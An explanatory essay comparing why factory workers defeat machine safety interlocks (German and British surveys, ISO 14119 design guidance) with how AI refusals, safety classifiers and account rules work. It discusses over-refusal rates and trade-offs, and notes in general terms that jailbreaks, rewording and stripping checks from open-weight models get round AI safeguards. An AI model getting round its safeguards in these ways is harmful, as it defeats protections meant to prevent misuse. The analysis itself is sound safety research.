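# Why people defeat safety interlocks, and what this implies for AI refusals

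## Interlocks and refusals: what each one stops, and how each is overridden

A safety interlock is a device that keeps a machine from running unless a safety condition is met, usually that a guard is closed. Factories fit interlocks to lathes, presses, robot cells and packaging lines, and workers sometimes disable them because they get in the way of the job. AI companies have since built something comparable into large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models refuse all or part of certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People try to get round refusals too, sometimes for bad reasons and sometimes because the request was harmless. Interlocks and refusals are both safeguards, a term that covers any guard, protective device or software check meant to prevent harm.

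### How a guard interlock works

A lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, can have a sliding door between the operator and the moving parts. IDEC's *Interlock Switches*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that the door's switch has two parts, a metal tongue (the actuator) on the door and a switch body on the frame. When the operator closes the door, the tongue enters the switch body and turns a small cam, and a spring pushes an electrical contact shut. Current then flows through the control circuit, which the control system treats as a sign that the door is closed. The lathe is now ready to run, but it does not start. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the international standard for these devices, defines a locking guard partly by the condition that closing and locking it does not by itself start the hazardous movement.

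If the operator opens the door in the middle of a cut, the tongue turns the cam back and the cam forces the contact apart. The current stops, and the control system stops the lathe. The start button does nothing while the door is open. To restart, the operator closes the door, checks that nobody is in the way, and presses a separate start button, which IDEC says should be in a safe place.

This is enough for a machine that stops at once, but a large lathe coasts after the power goes off, so an operator could open the door and reach into a spindle that is still turning. Engineers add a lock to such machines. A spring pushes a rod into the cam and holds the door shut, and only an electric current can pull the rod back, so the door stays locked if the power fails. The control system supplies that current once it has separately detected that the movement has ended.

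In a badly designed interlock switch, the closed door presses a plunger that holds the contact shut, and only a spring pulls the contact apart when the door opens. If the spring breaks or the contact welds shut, the machine keeps running with the guard open. The trade magazine ISHN calls this failing to danger, and adds that anyone can defeat such a switch by pushing its plunger. In the better design, the opening door forces the contact apart through rigid parts, and a broken spring only stops the machine.

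The switch registers the position of a door. On a running lathe, an open door is a good but imperfect sign of danger, and much of the trouble with interlocks and refusals comes from the difference between the sign and the danger itself.

### Defeat, authorised bypass and component failure

Defeating a safeguard means deliberately making it ineffective without authorisation, either temporarily or permanently. ISO's definition for interlocks is narrower and covers foreseeable actions done by hand or with readily available objects. The objects it lists include screws, coins, adhesive tape, string, wire and uncontrolled spare keys, most of which take no skill to use.

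On 4 January 2022 a 65-year-old man was setting up a computer-controlled machine at Mountfield CNC, a manufacturer in the English Midlands, when its rotating saw caught him. He broke his neck and is paralysed from the chest down. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, found that someone had defeated the interlocks on the machine's guards, so that it could move with no guard in place. HSE did not say who had done this or why, but it said the company should have monitored its safeguards for tampering.

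Punishing people for defeating interlocks does not always stop them. In March 2010, two HSE inspectors visited a firm in Ashington, north-east England, and saw someone setting up a lathe with a spare key in the interlock, so that it could run at full speed with its doors open. According to the trade outlet IPESearch, an inspector had stopped work on the same two lathes four months earlier for the same reason.

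Component failure is unintentional, but it can injure people in much the same way. A press that forms metal sheets into wheelbarrows crushed the head of a worker, Wayne Hill, when it started unexpectedly during a repair. *Lapsed inspection regime costs company £25,000*, from the news site HRreview, reports that HSE found the interlocking guard was faulty. Better parts and regular inspection address such faults. They do little about a spare key, because the switch with the key in it is working as its maker intended.

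An authorised bypass is a suspension of a safeguard that someone with the authority to do so has permitted and recorded, with a time limit and other precautions while the safeguard is off. It is easily confused with defeat that managers tolerate. *Bypassed interlock leads to prosecution* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2015) describes a case at Swan Mill Paper in Kent, where engineers used interlock keys to override the guards while they looked for faults, with the company's knowledge. One engineer defeated the interlock on a door to get a better look at a wrapping fault and trapped his hand, and HSE prosecuted the company. He could have inspected the fault under an authorised bypass if the company had issued a permit for that one diagnosis, slowed the machine to a crawl and restored the guard afterwards.

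OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is similar to a factory permit. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the programme loosens restrictions for security specialists whose identity or organisation the company has verified. Monitoring stays on, and the most dangerous categories of help stay blocked. The match is not exact, because the limits OpenAI describes concern the scope of the work more than its duration.

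### Where an AI system can refuse

A request to a commercial model can fail at several points, and it is not always obvious to the user which one stopped it.

The most familiar safeguard is the model itself. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developer trains it further on examples of requests that it should decline. Refusing then becomes part of how the model responds, as its grammar is, so there is no separate switch for a user to defeat. But this learned tendency can fail in situations unlike those in the training. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the system so that it produces what its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concedes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

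Companies therefore put other checks around the model. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests, or answers as the model produces them, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. OpenAI uses two stages for Astra. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and passes anything relevant to a slower system that sorts the answer into a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. Some other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, and can pause the text on the user's screen until a second check is complete. To override these safeguards, a user has to get past the classifier and also get a useful answer from the model. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to share a weakness.

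When a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, is blocked, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing outright. Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, says that the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. It also says that the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

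Finally, there are rules attached to the account. OpenAI reviews accounts whose activity crosses certain risk thresholds, and may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts that it rates as higher risk, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds, the model itself refuses a broader range of cybersecurity questions. One person may thus get an answer where another, typing the same words, gets a refusal. Overriding a rule of this sort is a matter of identity more than of wording: the person needs an account with a better standing, which may mean false particulars or somebody else's credentials. (When a developer publishes the model's parameters, producing what the field calls an open-weight model, the owner of a copy can remove the outer checks altogether and retrain the rest.)

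A hard stop is one that the person it stops cannot override, while a soft stop lets that person continue after a warning or a stated reason. The lathe door is a hard stop, and most refusals are meant to be hard stops too. Some AI products also have soft stops. When OpenAI's monitoring pauses a task because the model may be exceeding its instructions, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and let it continue.

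Defeating a refusal is harder to distinguish from ordinary use than defeating the interlock on a factory door. Anthropic advises blocked users that editing the message before trying again often helps. A nurse who rewords an innocent question about a poison is following this advice. Someone who does the same to obtain a weapon is attempting a jailbreak, but the classifier cannot observe the difference in purpose.

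### Missed dangers and needless stops

Every safeguard that has to tell dangerous situations from harmless ones makes two kinds of error. It can miss a danger, or it can stop something safe. Engineers call a needless stop a nuisance trip or spurious trip. The AI counterpart is over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request. In IDEC's example of a nuisance trip, an operator slams a door, which bounces and opens only one of a switch's two contacts. The control system treats the mismatch as a fault and the machine will not run, although nobody was in danger.

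A classifier in effect scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, because the two groups overlap in the middle of the scale. Raising it blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Only a classifier that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors at once.

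The threshold for blocking a request depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless stop. Suppose a missed danger does harm *M*, a needless stop does harm *N*, and a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N* / (*N* + *M*). If a missed danger is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the developer should block anything with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. About 999 in 1,000 requests at that threshold are innocent, so a developer who fears a catastrophe will deliberately stop many harmless people.

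Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, a band it calls a safety margin. For the launch of Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier release. Anthropic says the margin also helps against minor jailbreaks, because one may let a user make these probably harmless requests without reaching anything dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for a wide margin, but it leaves out the frustration that may prompt people to look for jailbreaks.

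Outside tests show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded versions of two OpenAI models on a mix of requests they should refuse and requests they should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the harmful requests, compared with 33.8% for its predecessor, while its needless refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. The comparison illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure it, because it is between two different models rather than two threshold settings on the same model.

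A more accurate classifier can ease the trade-off. Anthropic later rewrote its biology classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained it, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. The company says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no figure for this, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from looser rules.

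### The question that the cases can test

The calculation above assumes that people accept the stop and go away. If they do not, the two errors are no longer separate, because enough needless stops may lead somebody to defeat the safeguard, which then misses everything. In a hypothetical case, an interlock catches 99 in 100 dangerous openings when working, but workers have disabled it a third of the time, so it catches only 66. A less sensitive interlock that catches 95 and that nobody disables is much safer.

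Whether a safeguard that stops harmless work gives people a reason to defeat it is an empirical question. If it does, a second question is whether removing that reason protects the safeguard better than making it harder to defeat. ISO provides for both approaches. It defines coded actuators with more than 1,000 variations, so a spare actuator is unlikely to work in place of the right one, and it devotes a clause to "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat".

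One objection to putting much weight on motive is that not all of the incentive to defeat a safeguard comes from the safeguard's errors. The incentive is whatever a person gains in a task by disabling it, such as speed, visibility or less effort. IDEC mentions operators who find it troublesome to open and close the door for every workpiece, and others who want to make adjustments while the machine is running. The second group is in real danger and the interlock should stop them, but they will still want to defeat it unless the machine offers another way to make adjustments. An attacker who wants a working cyberweapon is a harder case, because reducing needless refusals would not weaken that motive. The argument from motive is most plausible for people with legitimate purposes, and their share of those who override refusals is not yet known.

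Evidence on these questions from factories consists of surveys, inspections and accident reports. It includes no population data and no randomised trial, since nobody would randomly assign workers to lathes with and without a working door switch. Cars and hospitals fill part of the gap. New American cars in 1974 had an interlock that prevented starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts, which made it possible to measure how a whole population of drivers responded. In hospitals, prescribing software allowed researchers to randomly assign clinicians to a hard stop or the usual system and compare what happened to their patients.

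## How often German and British factory workers defeat safeguards, and why

German accident statistics do not record whether someone had defeated a safeguard before an injury, and nobody routinely counts defeated safeguards on machines where no injury has happened. Researchers have therefore asked people who inspect or supervise factories how common defeat is. Two German surveys did this on a fairly large scale, and the earlier one also examined about 200 machines with defeated safeguards to find out what the operators gained. A small British study asked similar questions of people who work with computer-controlled machine tools.

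### Two German estimates

German employers insure their workers through industry-specific accident insurers, which also inspect factories and belong to an umbrella organisation, DGUV (German Social Accident Insurance). In 2004 a research team working for the insurers handed out a short questionnaire about metalworking machines, mainly at training centres, and got 940 back. About 65% came from inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest from other people on the courses. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Defeating safeguards on machines") that there had been no reliable estimates of how often people defeated safeguards.

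The questionnaire asked what percentage of safeguards workers had defeated. In DGUV's annexes to the study, the average answers are 14.1% permanently and 22.7% temporarily, which together make the 37% that later publications quote. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation for the temporary figure of 20 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Inspectors' answers add up to about 38%, and those of company safety specialists to about 32%. Specialists know their firm's machines better than visiting inspectors do, but also have more reason to think well of them. DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) describes the study's aim as "a rough estimate", which fairly describes the 37%.

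Between 2020 and 2022, DGUV's research institute surveyed 839 people, this time in all industries. Just under 70% were safety professionals. The average estimate in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* was that safeguards were out of action on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Temporary defeat means that someone disables the safeguard for a particular task and restores it afterwards. Permanent defeat is worse because it also endangers people who do not know about it. The estimate was 39.6% for wood and metal firms, 22.4% for the chemical industry and 23.6% for the sector that covers energy, textiles, electrical goods and media.

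The respondents to this survey selected themselves. DGUV advertised it at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media, and Mining Report's *Playing Dangerously with Fire* invited all company safety experts to take part. People who had trouble with defeated safeguards may have been keener to answer, which would make the estimate too high. The mix of company sizes may have made it too low. Firms with fewer than 50 workers supplied only 14% of respondents, while those with 250 or more supplied 55.8%. Respondents from the small firms put the share of affected machines at 37.1%, against 23.1% in the large ones, so giving small firms more weight would raise the average.

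### Why 37% and 27% do not show a decline

The earlier figure of 37% is a share of safeguards and the later figure of 27% is a share of machines, so they don't show that workers defeated safeguards less often. In a workshop with ten machines and four guards on each, defeating one guard on five of the machines would put 12.5% of the guards out of action but affect 50% of the machines. In their own DGUV press statement on the 2006 study, the insurers announced that 37% of *machines* were affected, although the questionnaire had asked about safeguards.

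The surveys also covered different industries. The 2004 questionnaire covered metalworking, where defeat seems to be unusually common, while the later survey covered everything from chemicals to textiles. The later survey's most comparable figure, 39.6% for wood and metal firms, is slightly higher than the 2004 figure. That doesn't show an increase either, since it is still a percentage of machines rather than safeguards and includes woodworking.

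In the later survey, 57.3% of respondents thought that workers defeated fewer machines than ten years earlier, 18.5% thought they defeated more, and the rest saw no change. This is better evidence of a decline than the comparison of 37% with 27%, but it is still weak because it depends on people's memory of a decade, and almost a quarter of the respondents had ten years' professional experience or less. Both surveys suggest that defeat is common, but they can't establish whether it has become rarer.

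### What operators gain

The 2004 questionnaire also asked respondents to explain in their own words why people defeat safeguards, and they gave 1,605 reasons. About 43% concerned time: working faster, pressure to meet deadlines or targets, and higher output. Another 15% were about convenience and 11% about the poor design of a machine or its safeguard. Ignorance of the danger, or indifference to it, also made up about 11%. However, most of these answers came from people who do not run the machines themselves, and they may call something convenience when the operator sees it as the only way to get the job done.

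The second part of the study is therefore more informative about motive. Whenever the insurers' inspectors found a defeated safeguard on a routine visit, or somebody pointed one out, they filled in a longer questionnaire about it, for a total of 202 machines. Because all of these machines had a defeated safeguard, the sample cannot show how common defeat is, and it includes no intact machines for comparison. It probably also contains too many defeats that are easy to see, such as a spare actuator in a door switch, and too few changes to software. The operators' views are partly second-hand, because operators answered the questions about themselves in 70 cases, while an inspector answered them in 96, usually without the operator.

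The questionnaire listed ten ways in which a safeguard might hinder work, each with a score from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very strongly). Obstructing the view of the work scored highest, at 2.6. Limiting what the machine could do, slowing the work and interrupting the process each scored about 2. When respondents were asked what they gained from defeating the safeguard, 23% mentioned faster work or higher productivity. On average, respondents estimated that clearing a fault would take 59% longer with the safeguard in place, but this average comes from only 68 answers, and a few estimates of 200% to 600% raise it.

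On many machines, the manufacturer had provided no safe way to do the job. DGUV (2006) notes that workers have to bypass some safeguards to do maintenance at all. On 100 of the 202 machines, workers had defeated safeguards for automatic operation, in which the machine runs its program by itself. According to the study's technical analysis, 60 of these 100 machines had no safe way for an operator to intervene by hand when necessary. For work outside automatic operation, such as setting up, the figure was 63 out of 82. The study's overview gives a much lower share, 30 to 40%, and does not explain the difference, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

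The researchers give an example from computer-controlled lathes. Operators sometimes need to polish a part with emery cloth, or to bring the tool up until it just scratches the part. The lathe has a set-up mode for work with the door open, but the spindle turns too slowly in this mode for either job. Operators therefore defeat the door switch and work in automatic mode at full speed.

Workers defeated the safeguards on a further 40 machines even though these allowed safe manual work during automatic operation. They usually complained of lost time on lathes and milling machines, and of an obstructed view on machining centres, which carry out several cutting operations in one enclosure. The researchers were sceptical about the second complaint because coolant and flying metal chips hide the workpiece even when the door is open. If they are right, some operators defeat safeguards for a benefit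 they do not get, and a better window would not necessarily change their behaviour.

Responses to the later survey fit this account. Asked when workers most often defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents chose troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% setup and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. All of these tasks require someone to watch the machine closely and move its parts precisely, while a guard is designed to keep people away from moving parts.

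Reports of defeat also varied by type of safeguard. In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said movable guards, including interlocked doors, were frequently or permanently defeated. Fewer said this of fixed guards (32.1%) or of protective devices such as light barriers (14.9%), which stop the machine when someone breaks a beam. DGUV attributes the low figure for protective devices to workers finding them less of a hindrance, since a light barrier doesn't block their view or get in the way of their hands unless they reach into danger. This supports the idea that workers are less likely to defeat a safeguard when they have no incentive to. But light barriers may also be harder to defeat, or less common, and the survey did not separate these explanations.

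Defeating a safeguard often helps only with a particular task, but the danger can last much longer. In more than two thirds of the 202 cases, nobody restored the safeguard for automatic operation, even though respondents thought this would be quick on about 90% of the machines. Defeating it had taken 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. Switch manufacturers also told the researchers in confidence that they sold considerably more actuators than switches. A door switch needs only one actuator, so many of the extra ones were presumably used to defeat switches.

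Old equipment doesn't explain the problem, since 58% of the machines whose age the inspectors knew dated from 1995 or later, when European machinery law had become binding. The researchers suspect that manufacturers were unsure how to comply and enclosed their machines, which made them harder to work with. This is plausible, but the factories the inspectors visited may simply have had more new machines than old ones.

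Apfeld and colleagues conclude that as long as workers can run a machine only by getting round its safeguards, making the safeguards harder to defeat will only change how workers do it. They inferred this from what operators said they gained, and did not test it by redesigning machines and measuring what happened. They still recommend better switches and concealed fixings, but as a supplement to safeguards that do not obstruct the work. DGUV's institute has since developed a method for rating the incentive to defeat safeguards in each task. Respondents to the later survey gave less priority to reducing that incentive. Asked which measures do most to prevent defeat, 53.5% chose safeguards that are harder to defeat, and 41.5% chose safeguards that are easier to use.

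### British operators of computer-controlled machines

HSE, the British regulator, commissioned research on the same behaviour among operators of CNC (computer numerical control) machines. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* reports that operators commonly defeated interlocks when setting the machine, running a new program for the first time to check it, clearing away metal chips, and removing rough edges from a part. Operators, supervisors and managers all regarded this as normal. HSE warns that the research was small and that its findings may not hold for British engineering as a whole.

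The researchers sorted what they heard into predisposing, enabling and reinforcing influences, terms common in research on health behaviour. In that field, a predisposing influence is a belief or attitude that inclines someone towards an action, an enabling influence is a skill or condition that makes the action possible, and a reinforcing influence is a reward or reaction that encourages the person to repeat it.

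Jeremy Procter, who runs a company that makes machine guards, gives a fuller account of the interviews in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*. Most of the reasons he reports fit the three headings, though he does not sort them that way. Many experienced operators believed they could work safely without a guard by standing back and running the machine slowly, and some people thought guards were there mainly so that designers could claim to meet the standards. These beliefs would be predisposing influences. Interlocks were easier to defeat on older machines and on manual machines with computer control added later, which would be an enabling influence. The reinforcing influences would include a clear view of the cutting tool, the time saved by clearing chips without stopping, and supervisors who ignored defeated interlocks.

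Some of the reasons concern the job more than the operator. Metal chips scratched the clear panels until operators could no longer see through them. Large or awkward parts did not fit behind the guard, especially in one-off jobs. Procter, which makes guards, argues that better ones would remove much of the incentive to defeat them. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the German study reached a similar one.

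German operators were similarly confident. In the 2006 study, inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on a six-point scale, while operators rated it at 2.53. More than 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe. The researchers' explanation is that someone who has worked at a defeated machine a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing will ever happen. Bravado does little to explain why people defeat safeguards, since only 3% regarded it as a sporting challenge.

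It's less clear that the operators were wrong about the danger. The ends of the scale described how bad an injury would be, from slight to fatal, not how likely it was. An operator who gave a low score may have meant that an accident was improbable, while the inspector was rating how badly the machine could injure a hand. Either way, warning signs are unlikely to help much, because the experienced British operators dismissed them as common sense that only apprentices needed.

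### Production pressure and managers who know

An operator who defeats a safeguard to save time often saves the employer time too. In the 2006 study, 83% of operators thought the defeat benefited their firm. The firm tolerated defeat in about 60% of cases and expected it in 14%. Colleagues applied strong pressure in 10%. Operators' pay depended on output in 28% of cases and did not in 52%, with no information for the rest. Without comparable figures for machines with intact safeguards, it is unclear whether paying by output makes defeat more likely.

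Manufacturers sometimes encourage it too. In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's service or installation staff had shown the customer how to defeat the safeguard, and ten machines had come with a key, a code or other means of doing so. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees defeat safeguards on their premises, mostly during installation and test runs.

The later survey treated management tolerance in more detail. Just over half of the respondents, 50.7%, knew of at least one case in which a superior had been aware that a safeguard was defeated. Only 16.9% could rule it out. The two groups gave very different answers to the other questions:

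| | Defeat tolerated | Defeat not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident due to defeat | 36.8% | 17.9% |

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Otto 2022), a summary by the survey's author, reports a statistically significant link between tolerance and both defeat and accidents. Otto concludes that superiors are the best protection until every workplace has safeguards that are easy to use and hard to defeat.

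Statistical significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that tolerance causes defeat. The survey identified tolerance by asking whether a superior had known of a case, so firms with more defeat would look more tolerant even if their managers were no different. For example, if superiors notice one defeat in ten, whatever their attitude, the chance that they have noticed at least one is 19% in a firm with two defeats and 88% in a firm with 20. An accident also brings a defeated safeguard to a manager's attention, so some of the link between tolerance and accidents may exist because accidents make firms look more tolerant.

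Company size also complicates the comparison. In small firms, 59.1% of respondents said a manager had known of a case, compared with 45% in large firms, and small firms also had more defeated machines. Small firms were much less likely to consider the problem when buying a machine, so unsuitable equipment could account for part of the difference. Finally, one person answered all the questions for each firm, and someone with a low opinion of its management might give negative answers throughout.

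Managers probably still make some difference, since they set the production targets, buy the machines and decide whether anyone gets into trouble. In the British interviews, supervisors ignored defeat that everybody considered normal, which suggests how tolerance could sustain it. But the German figures cannot show how much defeat would disappear if managers stopped tolerating it. If operators had no other way to clear a fault, stricter management might lead to fewer defeats, more production stoppages, or better-hidden defeats.

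Managers can face serious legal consequences for tolerating defeated safeguards. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a fatal accident at a German glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed a light barrier. A court gave the firm's management a prison sentence and a fine for grossly negligent killing, because they had tolerated the removal. People in maintenance and production management also had to pay fines.

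### How many accidents defeat causes

In the later survey, 25.7% of the safety professionals who responded said that defeating a safeguard had already led to an accident in a company they worked for or supervised. Another 27.1% knew of a near accident. These figures can't be turned into an annual rate because the question covered any time in the past, and one respondent might be responsible for several companies.

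DGUV's 2021 leaflet, citing expert judgement, attributes more than a quarter of all machine accidents to defeated safeguards and infers that there must be several thousand such accidents a year. The 2004 questionnaire produced almost the same share, an average of 24.8%, but the answers varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 24.6 percentage points, that this average is only a rough estimate.

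Apfeld's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011), a set of lecture slides, puts the toll in Germany in 2008 more precisely, at 10,000 accidents and eight deaths, but does not explain the calculation. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, presented about 10,000 injuries a year as a finding of the new survey. None of the survey's 16 questions was about the number of accidents, and the figure had appeared in the slides years before the survey began.

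Inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near accidents on the 202 defeated machines they examined, but the researchers caution that defeat did not necessarily cause every one. Working out how much defeat adds to the risk would also require the same information for similar machines with working safeguards, which no one collected.

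## ISO 14119: a standard that tells designers to remove the motive first

The German researchers concluded in 2006 that operators will keep defeating safeguards as long as that is the only way to get the work done. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, turns a similar idea into instructions for machine designers. They should first install the interlock soundly, then check whether operators would have a reason to defeat it. If so, they should try to remove that reason by changing the machine. They have to make the interlock harder to defeat only if that fails.

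### How the standard changed

ISO first published the standard in 1998 and amended it in 2007, citing research that operators often tried to defeat interlocks, mainly because of shortcomings in the machine's design. Most of the amendment concerned ways to make defeat harder, but designers could leave these out if they removed the foreseeable reason for defeat, for instance by adding operating modes in which people could do every foreseeable task safely and efficiently. ISO said this could prevent "any defeat of the safety function", a stronger claim than it made for any other measure. It probably made the stronger claim because hiding a switch only stops people who would have tampered with that switch, whereas someone with no reason to defeat an interlock won't look for another method.

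The 2013 edition made the check for a motive part of a procedure, which *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a guide from the interlock seller Fortress Safety, describes as a four-step process. ISO (2013) still headed the clause "Design to minimize defeat possibilities of interlocking devices", and the 2024 edition replaced "defeat possibilities" with "the motivation to defeat". This is mainly a change of emphasis, because the clause still contains the measures that make defeat harder. The main changes that ISO lists for 2024 concern other matters, such as test procedures and trapped-key interlocks, which prevent a person from running the machine and opening the guard at the same time by requiring the same key for both.

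### The four steps

The designer begins with basic measures that apply to every interlock, such as mounting the switch and its actuator so they stay in position. Some switches are unsuitable from the start. An uncoded proximity switch senses a nearby object without touching it, and may respond to any piece of metal. According to Fortress Safety, designers may use such a switch only if they can foresee that nobody will defeat it. *Understanding and preventing bypassing of safeguards on machinery through an assessment tool* (Haghighi, 2020), a doctoral thesis from Montreal, gives an example from a study of accident reports, where workers had permanently attached pieces of metal to these sensors.

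Next, the designer checks for a motive by listing the tasks people will do on the machine, including setup, cleaning and repairs, and considering what they would gain in each by defeating the interlock. *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices* (Tomei, 2012), a column by a Canadian engineer, offers eleven questions to help with this. They include whether the person would work faster or more precisely, see or hear better, use less effort, walk less or avoid interruptions. Tomei had reviewed at least two machines that nobody could use because of their safeguards.

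If there is a motive, the designer tries to remove it, for example by improving the view through the guard, moving a control outside the danger zone or adding an operating mode. The designer then needs measures that make defeat harder only if a motive remains.

### Special operating modes

A special operating mode lets a person do the blocked task with the guard open, under restrictions that make it much less dangerous. *Preventing the defeating of protective devices* (Otto, 2019), a checklist from DGUV's research institute, lists the conditions for setting up a running machine this way. Automatic control must be off, the speed or power must be lower if possible, and the operator must use an enabling device, a switch that allows movement only while somebody holds it.

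On a milling machine, which cuts metal with a rotating tool, the setter might turn a key selector from automatic to setup. This stops the machine and prevents the automatic program from running. The setter then opens the door and picks up a hand-held control with an enabling switch, which typically has three positions. While the setter holds the switch in the middle position, a button or handwheel can move the tool in small steps. If the setter lets go, or clenches the switch in alarm, the tool stops. Returning the selector to automatic restores the ordinary interlock.

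The lower speed gives the setter time to react. If the tool normally travels at 30 metres a minute and the setup mode limits it to two, then in the 0.3 seconds that someone might take to release the switch, it would move one centimetre instead of 15. The key selector allows only one mode at a time and lets the employer decide who may use the setup mode. In effect, the designer has built an authorised bypass into the machine, with precautions that chemical plants usually have to write into a permit.

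A mode with too many restrictions leaves operators with a motive to bypass the safeguard, as on the German lathes whose setup mode was too slow for polishing. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah, 2020) gives a quarter of full speed as an example of a reduced speed. That speed would suit some tasks and be useless for others.

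Haghighi cites a more permissive mode that Blaise and Welitz described in 2010 for people who have to watch a machine at work. Authorised workers wear protective equipment and enter an observation zone, which has a stop control, while the production safeguards are off. The machine has to stop whenever they change modes. This is more dangerous than a slow setup mode, but probably less dangerous than defeating a door switch and taking no precautions.

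Designers can remove some motives without adding a new mode. Otto suggests a peephole, a camera or a mirror when operators defeat a guard because it blocks their view. For adjustments while the process is running, the manufacturer can provide controls outside the danger zone, electronic fine adjustment or a probe that finds the zero position.

### A milling machine in the German incentive matrix

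DGUV's research institute designed a spreadsheet, the incentive matrix, for finding motives before a machine is built. ISO included it in the 2013 edition as guidance, so designers do not have to use it. As Haghighi describes it, the designer fills in one matrix for each safeguard, with a row for each task and the operating mode in which people do it. In each row, the designer records whether the task is permissible in that mode and whether a person can do it without defeating the safeguard. If both answers are yes, the designer goes through a list of possible benefits of working without the safeguard and marks each as absent, minor or significant.

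The spreadsheet then rates the incentive to defeat:

- **Low:** both answers are yes, and there is no benefit.
- **Present:** both answers are yes, but there is at least one minor or significant benefit.
- **High:** at least one answer is no, so the designer has to improve the machine.

An imaginary milling machine has an interlocked door and only an automatic mode. In normal production, the operator loads a part, closes the door and starts the program. The operator can do this without defeating the interlock, but the window is small and opening the door would give a slightly better view, so the motive to defeat it is rated "present". During setup, the setter has to watch the gap between the tool and the workpiece while the tool moves. The tool can't move with the door open, and the view through the window isn't good enough, so the motive is rated "high". It is also "high" for fault clearance,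 because a technician has to watch the tool changer's jammed arm move to find where it sticks.

The manufacturer now adds the setup mode described above. The technician can move the arm a little at a time, which is better than full speed for finding the fault, and so gains nothing by defeating the interlock. The setter can also do the job in this mode, but more slowly than at full speed, so defeating the interlock still has a minor benefit.

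| Task | Automatic mode only | With a setup mode | Reason for the new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Present | Present | The view is still slightly better with the door open |
| Setup | High | Present | The task is possible, but slow |
| Fault clearance | High | Low | Slow movement suits the task |

The designer could reduce the rating for production to "low" by fitting a larger window. For setup, the designer could check whether a higher speed would still be safe. If it would not be, some motive remains, and the next step is to make the interlock harder to defeat.

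The matrix is crude because its formula checks only whether there is any benefit. One minor benefit produces the same rating as ten significant ones. Tomei recommends scoring each benefit and considering the total, since several small benefits may together be enough to make someone defeat a safeguard.

A more serious weakness is that the matrix covers only the tasks the designer lists, so it will show no problem with a task the designer doesn't know about, such as polishing on a lathe. Haghighi adds that designers know little about the stress and safety culture in the factories that will buy the machine, and reports finding no sign that anyone had tested or validated the matrix.

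### What makes an interlock harder to defeat

The 2007 amendment says designers should decide how difficult to make an interlock to defeat by considering how likely people are to try and how dangerous the result would be. Each measure obstructs a particular method of defeat, and most leave others open.

Coding makes it harder to use a spare actuator, because a coded switch responds only to an actuator with the right code. ISO calls the coding low-level if there are one to nine variations, medium-level if there are 10 to 1,000, and high-level if there are more. Suppose a workshop has 20 spare actuators with random codes. If there are 10 possible codes, the chance that at least one spare fits a given switch is about 88%. If there are 1,000, the chance is about 2%. Both switches count as medium-level, so designers who are worried about spares need to check the number of codes.

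Even high-level coding doesn't stop an operator from unscrewing the door's own actuator and putting it into the switch. Designers can therefore attach the actuator with welds, rivets, glue or one-way screws, which turn only in the tightening direction. ISO also suggests drilling out the heads of ordinary screws. Removing the actuator then takes longer and leaves visible damage, though replacing a broken one also takes longer. Operators can get around these measures with a spare actuator, so Otto advises buyers to make sure the manufacturer doesn't supply spares with the machine, and to lock away or destroy any already in circulation.

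A concealed switch is hard to reach while the guard is open. On a sliding door, a fixed cover can leave room for the door's own tongue but not for a hand holding a spare. On some hinged guards, the open guard blocks access to the switch. The operator would have to remove parts of the machine to defeat the switch, which takes time and makes the defeat easier for a supervisor to notice.

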